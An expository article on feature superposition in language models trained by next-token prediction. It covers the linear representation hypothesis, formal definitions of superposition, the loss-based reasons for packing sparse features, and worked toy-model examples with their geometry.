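# Superposition of features in language models trained by next-token prediction

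## What superposition is and how it differs from a neuron with several meanings

A neural network uses superposition when it stores more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". A layer with m dimensions can have at most m directions at right angles to one another, so a network that stores more than m features in it has to use directions that overlap. Researchers took up the idea mainly to explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Overlapping directions are one possible cause, but such neurons can also arise without them.

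### One token's path through a language model

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or word pieces) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training by next-token prediction uses a very large body of text and adjusts the network's weights so that the token that did come next gets a high probability. Nobody labels French text as French or specifies which properties of a text matter.

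When a language model processes the token "Barack" at the end of a text, it first looks up that token's vector in an embedding matrix. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that all layers read from and add to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Its value at any depth is the token's embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Its width ranges from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

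Apart from some rescaling steps, each layer makes two additions to the stream. The attention heads make the first. Each head assigns a weight to every position up to the present one, takes a weighted sum of the stream's vectors at those positions, and adds a linear transformation of that sum to the stream at the present position. This brings information from earlier tokens to "Barack", such as the fact that the text is in French. The feed-forward block, or MLP, makes the second addition, working on one position at a time. Each MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream's coordinates and applies a nonlinear function, such as the commonly used ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A second matrix maps the neuron values back to the width of the stream, and the block adds the result. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

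After the last layer, the unembedding compares the final vector h with one vector u(y) for each token y in the vocabulary. The score of a token is the dot product h · u(y), and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(y | text) = exp(h · u(y)) / Σ_z exp(h · u(z))

A model with no layers between embedding and unembedding could learn only which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Any other information about the context has to reach the output through what the layers add to the residual stream.

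### Features as directions

Researchers have no agreed definition of a feature. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) treat a feature as a function from texts to numbers, so it exists whether or not any model represents it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three working definitions and lean towards one based on the neurons of a sufficiently large model.

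There is more agreement on how a model is supposed to store features. Suppose a layer of width m represents d features. On a given input, feature i has a value fᵢ, which is zero when the feature is absent, and it has a fixed feature direction wᵢ, a vector with m coordinates. The layer's activation is then the sum

h = Σᵢ fᵢ wᵢ

If "French" has the value 1, "legal text" has the value 0.5 and every other feature is absent, then h is the direction for "French" plus half the direction for "legal text". h is linear in the values fᵢ, but those values can depend on the text in complicated, nonlinear ways.

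The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that activations have this form. Some evidence supports it. In word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". Linear classifiers on a model's activations, called probes, can detect many properties of a text, and adding a direction to the activations can change the output in the expected way.

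The evidence is uneven, though. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) notes that one well-known set of word embeddings solved 75% of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30% in a larger one. In the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the days of the week form a circle instead of lying along single directions. The result can also depend on which features researchers probe for. In a small transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello, probes for "black" and "white" pieces reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%.

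Counterexamples such as the circle refute the strong version of the hypothesis, that a network represents all its features as directions. The weak version, that it represents some features this way, is hard to refute because a feature that fails the test may not be one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim tied to a specific model, layer, feature and dataset, and they observe that much of the literature assumes the hypothesis to justify its tools. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats it as a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they count as the same. Claims about superposition have the same weakness because they presuppose the sum above, so they are only as strong as the evidence that a layer's activations have that form.

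A second assumption, usually made along with the first, is that features are sparse. Each feature is absent on most inputs, so only a few of the fᵢ are nonzero at once. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) includes this in its hypothesis by limiting how many features one input can activate. Sparsity narrows what can count as a feature. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, illustrates this with a library of books in several languages. "This book is in English" can be a sparse feature of that library, but "language" cannot, because every book has one.

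### The two conditions for superposition

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, define superposition by two conditions on a set of features, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, adopt them:

1. Overlap. For every feature i in the set there is another feature j in the set whose direction is not at right angles to it, so that wᵢ · wⱼ ≠ 0.
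2. Recoverability. A single decoder, meaning a function from the activation h back to feature values, estimates every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance ε.

The second condition measures the quality of an estimate f̂ᵢ by

Rᵢ² = 1 − E[(fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)²] / Var(fᵢ)

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 is no better than always guessing the feature's average value. The condition requires Rᵢ² ≥ 1 − ε for every feature in the set. The decoder may be of any kind, including a nonlinear one.

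Three features in a plane show how both conditions can hold. Their directions have length 1 and are 120° apart, so the dot product of any two is −1/2. If only the first feature is active, with positive value t, then the dot products of h with the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The two negative numbers are interference from the first feature in the readings of the other two. A ReLU sets them to zero and leaves t, the correct value. Two dimensions can therefore hold three features without decoding errors, as long as no two features are active together.

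If all three features are active with equal values, their directions cancel and h is zero. An input with none of the features also gives h = 0, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases. Whether the features can be recovered therefore depends on how often they occur together as well as on the angles between their directions.

Neither condition depends on the number of dimensions. Two features in a plane with directions 60° apart satisfy both, because a decoder can separate them perfectly. As Garg and colleagues point out, a probe for "cat" picks up nothing from "happy" if the probe is at right angles to the direction for "happy", whatever the angle between the two feature directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, by contrast, Elhage and colleagues use "superposition" to mean having more features than dimensions. The two definitions partly coincide when a layer has more than m features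 with nonzero directions, because some of those directions must then overlap. The number of features alone does not determine whether a decoder can still recover their values.

Researchers can check the conditions directly in a small artificial network, where the feature directions are weights they can inspect. In a trained language model, nobody knows the features beforehand, so researchers have to estimate the directions before they can check whether they overlap.

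### Why a neuron with several meanings is not proof

A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated properties, whatever the cause. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons seem to be common. When GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of them. This is indirect evidence, because a neuron that responds to a single intricate property can also be hard to describe briefly.

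The definition includes the word "seemingly" because a neuron may track a single concept that no observer has recognised. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) concede that they cannot rule out some deep commonality between a cat's paw and the front of a car, though they find it simpler to suppose that the network has grouped unrelated features. Olah and colleagues have direct evidence about the image neuron. When they generated images to excite it, they got cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shared property.

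Even a truly polysemantic neuron need not come from superposition. The simplest demonstration, which Shi and colleagues use, takes two features and two neurons. Let f₁ be "this text is French" and f₂ be "this is a legal text", and start with one neuron for each:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1), h = (f₁, f₂)

Now rotate both directions by 45°. With 1/√2 rounded to 0.71, this gives:

w₁ = (0.71, 0.71), w₂ = (−0.71, 0.71), h = (0.71(f₁ − f₂), 0.71(f₁ + f₂))

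Both neurons are now polysemantic. The first goes up for French texts and down for legal ones, and the second goes up for both. But the dot product w₁ · w₂ is still zero, so w₁ · h gives exactly f₁ and w₂ · h gives exactly f₂. The rotation has lost no information and caused no interference. This is not superposition, because the first condition fails.

Superposition does imply that at least one neuron has several meanings. If a layer has more features than neurons, and each feature has a nonzero direction, at least one neuron must respond to more than one feature.

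Such a rotation is more natural in some parts of the network than in others. In the residual stream, one can rotate every vector, adjust the matrices that read from and write to the stream, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour, so the individual coordinates there are not special. Individual MLP neurons are special because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, and rotating their values would generally change what the model computes. This makes it plausible that features line up with MLP neurons, but does not guarantee it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other ways for a neuron to have several meanings without superposition, including nonlinear representations and a kind of memorisation that involves no meaningful features. Its author still expects superposition to account for a substantial part of the polysemanticity that researchers observe.

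### Where the idea came from

The ideas behind superposition are older than language models. In the early 1980s, Geoffrey Hinton and others were discussing distributed representations, in which many units together represent one thing. In the 1990s, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed sparse coding, which describes each signal as a sum of a few elements from a large dictionary.

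*Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016) connected superposition with multiple meanings in word embeddings. A word such as "tie" has several senses (clothing, a drawn match) but only one vector. Under a simplified model of how text is generated, the researchers proved that this vector is close to a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have as separate words, with each weight equal to that sense's share of the word's uses. To test this, they merged pairs of unrelated words into made-up words and trained new vectors for them. The cosine similarity between predicted and learned vectors was about 0.9 with ten pairs, and about 0.75 with 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary. They then used sparse coding to break 300-dimensional word vectors into about 2,000 shared directions, with at most five per word.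 For "tie", they found directions near "trousers", "scoreline" and "wires", and also, by mistake, one near "operatic".

The paper already uses the phrase "linear superposition", and its two thousand directions must overlap because they share only 300 dimensions. But a word's vector is the same in every sentence, and its weights reflect how often people use each sense. In a transformer's layer, the values fᵢ change with every input, which makes reading them back a problem.

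Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used "superposition" in 2020 to describe how an image network spread a car feature over neurons that mainly responded to other things. Two 2022 papers from the AI company Anthropic established the name "superposition hypothesis". *Softmax Linear Units*, in June, reserved "polysemanticity" for the observation that a neuron can have several meanings and "superposition" for one explanation of it, and said there was little evidence for that explanation. *Toy Models of Superposition*, in September, demonstrated the effect in small networks trained on artificial data.

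For language models, three questions follow. Why would training only on next-token prediction lead to superposition? How can researchers find superposed features without knowing their directions in advance? How much of the mixing inside these models has some other cause?

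## Why predicting text rewards storing more features than dimensions

Researchers expect next-token prediction to lead to superposition because storing more features than dimensions should lower the loss. Text probably has far more properties that help to predict it than a layer has dimensions, and most of them are rare enough to share dimensions without often interfering with each other.

For each token, the cross-entropy loss in nats is −ln P(y | text), where y is the token that came next. A model that gives the right token a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.30 nats on it, and raising the probability to 11% reduces the loss by about 0.1 nats. Training lowers the average loss over all tokens.

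### The premises

The argument has five premises:

1. Any property of a text that sharpens the prediction can lower the loss.
2. Broad text has very many such properties.
3. Most of them are rare.
4. A layer has too few dimensions to give each of them its own.
5. Rare features can share dimensions at little cost.

If all five hold, a model with overlapping features can reach a lower loss than a model of the same width that gives every stored feature a dedicated direction.

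When a predictor gains access to a new property, its lowest possible average loss falls by the mutual information between that property and the next token, given everything the predictor already uses. This quantity is never negative, and it is zero only if the property adds nothing to the prediction. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) give the example that a model will learn to tell the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge if doing so improves its predictions. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that the model will learn this, because training may not find the lower loss.

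The evidence that useful properties are numerous and rare comes largely from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rebuild a layer's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Their learned units are called latents. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They found latents for things as specific as the Golden Gate Bridge, and rarer concepts generally required larger dictionaries. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, so the average latent in the largest dictionary was active on fewer than one token in 110,000.

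These numbers support both premises, but they are not a count of the model's features. The researchers chose the dictionary sizes, and some of the sparsity comes from the method, because training penalised latent activity. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were never active on a sample of ten million tokens. The remaining latents, nearly 12 million, may not each represent a separate feature, because a dictionary can split one feature into several latents.

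The width of each layer in an open model is public, but nobody has directly measured how many useful features there are, so it is hard to tell whether a layer is too narrow to give each feature its own dimension. The clearest case is the output layer, where the vocabulary is usually larger than the width.

Arithmetic and experiments with small networks support the premise that sharing dimensions between features adds little to the loss. Suppose two independent features are each active on a fraction p of tokens. They collide when both are active, which happens on a fraction p² of tokens, or one in ten billion if p = 1/100,000. If storing the second feature lowers the loss by 0.1 nats whenever it is active, each collision would have to raise the loss by 10,000 nats to cancel the benefit.

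This calculation assumes that a feature causes errors only when another is also active. That was true of the three features in a plane only because a ReLU removed the interference. Shi and colleagues point out that with a linear readout, a single active feature causes errors, so errors occur at a rate of p.

### A million features in 4,096 dimensions

An invented example shows how large the incentive could be. Suppose a model could use a million features, each active on one token in 100,000 and each saving 0.1 nats when active. A single feature saves an average of only 0.000001 nats per token. All of them together save

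1,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.1 = 1 nat per token

A layer of width 4,096 that gave each feature its own orthogonal direction could hold only 4,096 of these features and would save about 0.004 nats. Even if interference destroyed 99% of the benefit, storing all million would still save 0.01 nats, more than twice as much.

The example assumes that interference is small, which is plausible for these numbers. On average, ten features are active at once. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of magnitude about 1/√4096, or 1/64. If each active feature has the value 1, the typical error in reading a feature is about √10/64, or 0.05. But the readings of the million or so absent features have errors of about the same size, and a nonlinearity has to remove them before they add up.

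It also assumes that the features' savings add up, which they often won't, because many properties of text carry the same information. Once a model has a feature for "this text is French", a feature for "the last ten words are French" saves almost nothing more. With such overlap, the million features would together save less than 1 nat, and a smaller set might capture most of that saving.

The assumption that all features are equally common matters even more. Suppose instead that a feature's frequency is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so that the hundredth most common feature is a hundred times rarer than the most common one. If an average of ten features are still active and each still saves 0.1 nats, the total saving is still 1 nat, but the 4,096 most common features account for 0.62 of it. Packing would still increase the saving, but by a factor of 1.6 instead of 244. A mixed arrangement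 would also become attractive, with dedicated directions for common features and shared ones for rare features.

### Features that do not help with the next token

The argument so far covers only features that help predict the next token. Trained models also store other features, which increases the number that must fit into the available dimensions. For example, a network that predicts Othello moves represents pieces that don't affect which moves are legal next.

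In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) ask which part of the training signal produces features that seem useless for predicting the next token. They define a feature more narrowly than usual, as the component of the residual stream along one direction, at one layer and one position. They call a feature useless for next-token prediction if an optimal predictor does not need it.

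Training changes the weights using the gradient of the loss, and the gradient reaches the weights along many paths through the network. For a chosen vector in the residual stream, Rofin and colleagues sort these paths into three groups:

- **Direct** paths run through the vector to the prediction of the immediate next token.
- **Pre-cached** paths run through the vector to predictions at later positions, whose attention heads can read from it.
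- **Shared** paths do not run through the vector at all. They still affect it, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position.

To separate the groups, the researchers compute the gradient twice, once normally and once while treating the chosen vector as a constant. The difference is the signal that passed through the vector. They prove that the parts add up exactly:

total gradient = direct + pre-cached + shared

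Estimating how much each part contributed to a feature takes two training runs. After the first, they fit a linear probe to find the feature's direction w. They then repeat the run with the same initial weights and the same order of data. At every step they compare the current model's vector r with the finished model's vector r* on the same text, using the mismatch

R = ½ (w · r − w · r*)²

The influence of a gradient component is the rate at which a small step along it would reduce R. If the steps are small, the influences summed over training approximately account for the initial mismatch.

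#### Toy tasks and Othello

Rofin and colleagues first tried two artificial tasks in which the features were useless for the first ten tokens and useful afterwards. In one, the model saw ten random tokens and then had to predict tokens drawn from the most frequent of them. In the other, it had to predict the tokens that had most often followed "A". This takes two steps of attention, one to mark the positions that come after an "A" and one to collect the tokens there.

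Some models were trained with pre-caching blocked, some with separate weights for the two halves of the sequence, and some with both changes. Models with both changes represented the features worst during the first ten tokens. Restoring either pre-caching or shared weights improved the probe results. Models without pre-caching never learned the "A" task, because training didn't reward the first step at the positions where it had to happen.

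The Othello experiment used a transformer with six layers and a width of 256, trained on random legal games. A square counted as useful on a given move if flipping its piece would change the set of legal next moves. Probes read useful squares better than useless ones at every layer, and the gap grew with depth. The researchers estimated these 95% confidence intervals for the total influence of each component:

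| Component | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless squares, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero. The model learned them anyway, mostly through weights it also used at positions where the same squares mattered. This helps to explain why earlier researchers found both recognisable and fragile boards in such models. The estimates come from a single training run and cover only the 16 central squares. They also don't test whether the model can store more features than dimensions, because 64 squares fit easily into 256 dimensions.

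#### Language models

Rofin and colleagues trained small four-layer language models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Blocking pre-caching raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29 nats. Yet probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well with and without pre-caching, and the direct influence on these features was much larger than the pre-cached one. Partway through training, however, the pre-cached signal began to drive the development of one exception, a feature for how far into the story a token comes. Simple syntax apparently develops because it helps predict the next token, while features for more global properties of a text may depend on their later use.

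Retraining a large model is too expensive, so for Google's Gemma 2 2B the researchers approximated the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence in the finished model. They removed one latent of a sparse autoencoder at one position and measured how much the predictions changed:

Q = (total change in later predictions) / (change in the immediate prediction)

The researchers measured change by the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Of 16,384 latents, 14,565 had enough effect to analyse. Latents related to code, mathematics or text structure were more likely to have a very high or very low Q. When the researchers amplified latents with a high Q, the model produced more code and punctuation than average.

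Unexpectedly, a simple predictor of tokens up to five places ahead relied less on latents with a high Q than on those with a low Q. Rofin and colleagues take this as evidence that a model's ability to look ahead comes mainly from overlap between what predicting the next token and predicting later tokens require, not from deliberate preparation. The method is limited here because Q describes only the neighbourhood of the finished model, not the training that led to it, and because a latent need not match a feature of the model.

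The experiments strengthen the premise that a model has many features to store. A vector in the residual stream carries information for predicting later tokens as well as the next one, along with by-products of weights that are useful elsewhere. These findings don't show that the features' directions overlap.

### What next-token training does to contexts and words

In a separate line of theory, *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) predicts the geometry from the statistics of the text. It starts from a table with a row for each vocabulary token and a column for each distinct context. An entry is 1 if the token ever follows the context in the training data, and 0 otherwise. The paper replaces the network with a simpler model in which each context's vector can take any value, and studies the limit as a penalty on large vectors shrinks to zero.

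In this limit, they prove that the token scores split into a finite part, which sets the relative probabilities of the tokens that do follow a context, and a part that grows without bound, which separates those tokens from the ones that never follow. Because the growing part dominates, the vectors for two contexts with the same set of possible next tokens end up pointing in the same direction, even if the frequencies of those tokens differ. When they tested this on a four-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 104 tokens and about 400 distinct contexts, they found similar patterns.

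In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) connect this geometry to meaning. They subtract each column's average from the table and apply a singular value decomposition, which breaks it into independent patterns ordered by strength. In a small dataset about living things, the strongest pattern separates animals from plants, and the next separates mammals from other animals. Stronger patterns also appear earlier in training. In a version of the problem that uses squared error instead of cross-entropy, a pattern of strength σ appears at a time proportional to 1/σ.

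Thousands of contexts come to share a few patterns, which is compression but not yet superposition, because each pattern can have its own dimension. The patterns lie at right angles to one another and are fewer than the vocabulary tokens, and the proofs about the limiting geometry assume a layer at least as wide as the vocabulary. Zhao and Thrampoulidis observe that single patterns are often hard to interpret and relate this to superposition, but patterns at right angles can also be hard to interpret. They leave open what happens in the narrower layers that are usual in practice.

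Long contexts raise another problem because almost all of them occur only once in the training data, each with a single next token. Two similar contexts may therefore have different next tokens. Classifier theory predicts that, with equally common labels and enough training, the final vectors will depend only on the label, and those for different labels will be equally far apart. The vectors would then not reflect any other similarity between the inputs.

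Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, tested this with artificial languages. In the simplest language, each of the 800 inputs combined an identifying number, a shade of red or blue, and a variant of one of four shapes. The model had to output one of eight labels, such as "red circle". Early in training, inputs that shared only a colour or only a shape had similar vectors. In the larger models, this structure later faded and the vectors moved towards the predicted arrangement.

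This is a reason for caution about the first premise of the loss-based argument. A model with enough capacity and training time can fit its training examples without keeping the properties they share. The incentive to store general features therefore depends on the model being unable to memorise everything, or on training stopping before it does. Both are plausible for a language model trained on very broad text, but the experiments with artificial languages do not show that either is true.

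### Where the argument could fail

There might be few useful features. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a hypothetical environment with ten million features and a model of width 10,000 that represents only ten of them. The definition of a feature allows this, and a large sparse dictionary is weak evidence against it because researchers choose its number of latents. Still, a model with so few features would miss every reduction in prediction loss that representing rarer properties offers.

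Useful features might also be dense. If 20,000 features were each active on half of all tokens and stored in random directions in a layer of width 4,096, about 10,000 would be active at once. The typical error in reading one feature would then be √(10,000/4,096), or about 1.6, which is larger than the value of 1 being read. For such features, dropping most of them could be better than storing them all.

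Features can be rare and still strongly related. If two of them always occur together, the p² in the argument becomes p, and a collision happens every time either one occurs. Strongly related features can also need fewer dimensions than unrelated ones. Zhao and Thrampoulidis found that combinations of five to seven patterns, each with a plus or minus sign, pick out categories such as past-tense verbs or proper names. Five patterns allow up to 32 combinations, so a count of features may exceed the number of dimensions only because it counts categories instead of the underlying patterns.

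Width may not be the factor that limits a model. A model has to compute a feature before it can store it, and it may lack the neurons or the training data to do so. In that case, freeing a dimension by packing features together helps little. In an undertrained model, the next improvement might come from estimating a common feature better instead of adding a rare one.

Finally, training might not find the packed arrangement even where it would help. Training often finds it in small networks with more features than dimensions, but the result depends on the loss. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs. With squared error, the network handled half of the inputs and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, it shared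 its neurons among all the inputs, using five to seven for each. The experiment did not test cross-entropy, which also penalises confident mistakes heavily and so may favour sharing.

### What is specific to predicting tokens

Most of the argument would apply to any objective that rewards many rare features in a network of limited width. The early example of a car feature spread over other neurons came from an image classifier. Training a network on the same text as a language model, but only to identify the text's language, would do little to reward a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, however varied the text.

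Next-token prediction is unusual in how many different features it rewards. The continuation of a text can depend on its grammar, its subject, its author's style or an obscure fact, and each may matter on only a few tokens. As Beckmann and Queloz stress, a feature in this setting is a distinction that helps with the task, so a model gains nothing from representing differences between texts that never affect any continuation. Because the model is trained to predict at every position, it can also learn features that don't help with the immediate next token, either because they help predict a later one or because they arise from weights that help at other positions.

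If this argument is right, the amount of superposition should depend on the breadth of the training text as well as the objective. A model trained only on Othello moves or children's stories has fewer useful features to store than a model of the same width trained on broad text, so it should need less superposition.

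## How sparse features come to share dimensions in small trained networks

According to the loss-based argument, a network with fewer dimensions than features will represent rare features in shared dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues tested this by training small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen.

### The toy model

The network compresses a list of feature values into a smaller number of dimensions and then tries to rebuild the list.

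1. Each input is a list f of d feature values. Independently of the others, each value is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1.
2. A matrix W compresses the list to m dimensions, with m smaller than d: h = Wf. Column i of W is the feature direction wᵢ, so h is the sum Σᵢ fᵢ wᵢ from the linear representation hypothesis.
3. The network rebuilds the list with the same matrix, a bias b and a ReLU: f̂ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b).
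4. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error Σᵢ Iᵢ (fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)². The importance Iᵢ is a fixed number that sets how much an error on feature i costs.

Before the bias and the ReLU, the network's estimate of feature i is

wᵢ · h = |wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ

The first term is the signal, which equals the feature's true value if wᵢ has length 1. The second is interference from other active features. If the network doesn't store a feature (wᵢ = 0), a positive bias lets it output the feature's average value. For a stored feature, a negative bias can push small amounts of interference below zero, where the ReLU removes them.

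Without the ReLU, such a network with m dimensions does best by storing the m most important features at right angles and dropping the rest, however sparse the features are. Elhage and colleagues trained networks that had the ReLU, with 20 features and 5 dimensions, making each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the network stored only the five most important, as it would without the ReLU. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them by letting their directions overlap. The less important features began sharing dimensions before the most important ones did.

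Each feature therefore ends up with a dedicated dimension, a shared one or none. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) reports a replication that trained a network with 32 features and 8 dimensions at p = 0.05, with importance falling by 10% from each feature to the next. The network stored 22 features and dropped the 10 least important. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) found that even identical features, which don't differ in importance, split into a stored group and a dropped group until the layer is wide enough for all of them.

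### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two independent features each have the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network has one dimension and stores the features in opposite directions, +1 and −1, so h = f₁ − f₂. It reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h).

| f₁ | f₂ | h | Reading of f₁ | Reading of f₂ | Total squared error |
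|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The readings are wrong only when both features are active, which happens with probability p², so the expected error is 2p². If the network instead gives the dimension to one feature and always reads the other as zero, the error is 1 whenever the dropped feature is active, so the expected error is p. At p = 0.05, the expected error is 0.005 if the features share the dimension and 0.05 if one is dropped.

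Sharing gives the lower error in this comparison whenever p is below 1/2. However, the network that drops a feature could use its bias to output the average value p instead of zero. That would lower its error to p(1 − p), or 0.0475 at p = 0.05, and move the break-even point to p = 1/3.

The result depends on the ReLU. By the R² score used in the definition of superposition, each feature has an error of p² and a variance of p(1 − p), so

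R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is about 0.95 at p = 0.05 and approaches 1 as the features become rarer. The best linear readout of the first feature, with a constant added, is p + h/2, which is wrong even when only the second feature is active. Its R² is exactly 1/2 for every p. The linear readout's total error over both features is p(1 − p), the same as for keeping one feature and guessing the average of the other, so sharing a dimension does not reduce the error when the readout is linear.

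Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, proved a similar result for many features. They measured how much a network reduces the error compared with one that always outputs zero. If the readout is linear, or if no directions overlap, the reduction is at most of order pm. If the readout cubes each estimate, the best reduction is of order pm³, provided there are more than m³ features and p is at most about 1/m³. Their features take positive and negative values symmetrically and their network has no bias, so the exact rates don't apply to the ReLU model.

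#### How importance changes the result

Suppose errors on the second feature count I times as much as errors on the first. Sharing then costs (1 + I)p², dropping the second feature costs Ip, and dropping the first costs p. Sharing is the cheapest of the three when

p/(1 − p) < I < (1 − p)/p

At p = 0.05, the two features should share a dimension unless one is more than 19 times as important as the other. At p = 0.3 the limit falls to 2.3 times, and at p = 0.5 no value of I makes sharing worthwhile.

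Elhage and colleagues mapped this trade-off for their own version, in which active features take values between 0 and 1. They varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and p from 1 to 0.01, and trained ten networks for each combination. The phase diagram has three regions, in which the network drops the second feature, shares the dimension between the two features, or gives it entirely to the second. The boundaries mostly matched a calculation comparing the losses of the three arrangements.

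The calculation considered only those three candidates. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, without a bias, and found another solution. When both features are common and important, the best weights can both be close to 1/√2, so the network stores roughly their sum and can't recover them separately. Overlapping directions alone therefore don't show that a network has packed features successfully, even in a network this small. McGrath also found that some changes between arrangements are gradual, which explains a blurred area in the phase diagram.

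### Three features in a plane

Three features with directions 120° apart cancel when all three are equally active, as the earlier example showed. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with colours. If red, green and blue have these directions, a dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) has the same vector as a salmon pink with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3). The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to every feature never changes h.

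If at most two features are active, the smallest of the three amounts must be zero, and h determines the other two. The toy model's readout still makes errors in this case. Suppose the first two features both have the value 1. Then h = w₁ + w₂, and its dot products with the three directions are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. The ReLU sets the third to zero, so the network identifies the right features but outputs half of each one's value. If the second feature's value is 0.4 instead, the first two dot products are 0.8 and −0.1, and the ReLU turns the −0.1 into zero. A decoder that used the fact that one feature is absent could recover both values.

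These errors are rare when the features are sparse. At p = 0.05, exactly two of three independent features are active on about 0.7% of inputs, and all three on about 0.01%.

### Pentagons and the negative bias

Five features in a plane can form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and have a dot product of 0.31, so an active feature causes positive interference in its neighbours' outputs, which a ReLU alone doesn't remove. A bias of −0.31 would remove it but would also reduce the active feature's own output from 1 to 0.69. The network can compensate by lengthening the feature vectors. If |wᵢ|² is 1.45 and the bias is −0.45, a feature with value 1 produces an output of 1, and its neighbours' outputs are 0.

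The correction is exact only for features at full strength. A feature with the value 0.5 is recovered as about 0.28, and any value below 0.31 is recovered as zero. Ivanitskiy and colleagues avoid this by allowing only the values 0 and 1 and asking only which features are active. A small negative bias, the same for every feature, then separates active from absent features when the overlaps are small and few features are active. Networks trained in experiments with many equally important features learn roughly this bias.

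### Fractions of a dimension

To measure how much of a dimension a feature gets, Elhage and colleagues define its dimensionality as

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. The denominator adds up how strongly all the stored features project onto the direction of feature i. A feature at right angles to all others has Dᵢ = 1. In an opposite pair, each feature projects fully onto the other's direction, so Dᵢ = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a triangle, the two other features each contribute (−1/2)² = 1/4, which gives 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. In a pentagon, the denominator is 2.5.

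| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated dimension | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

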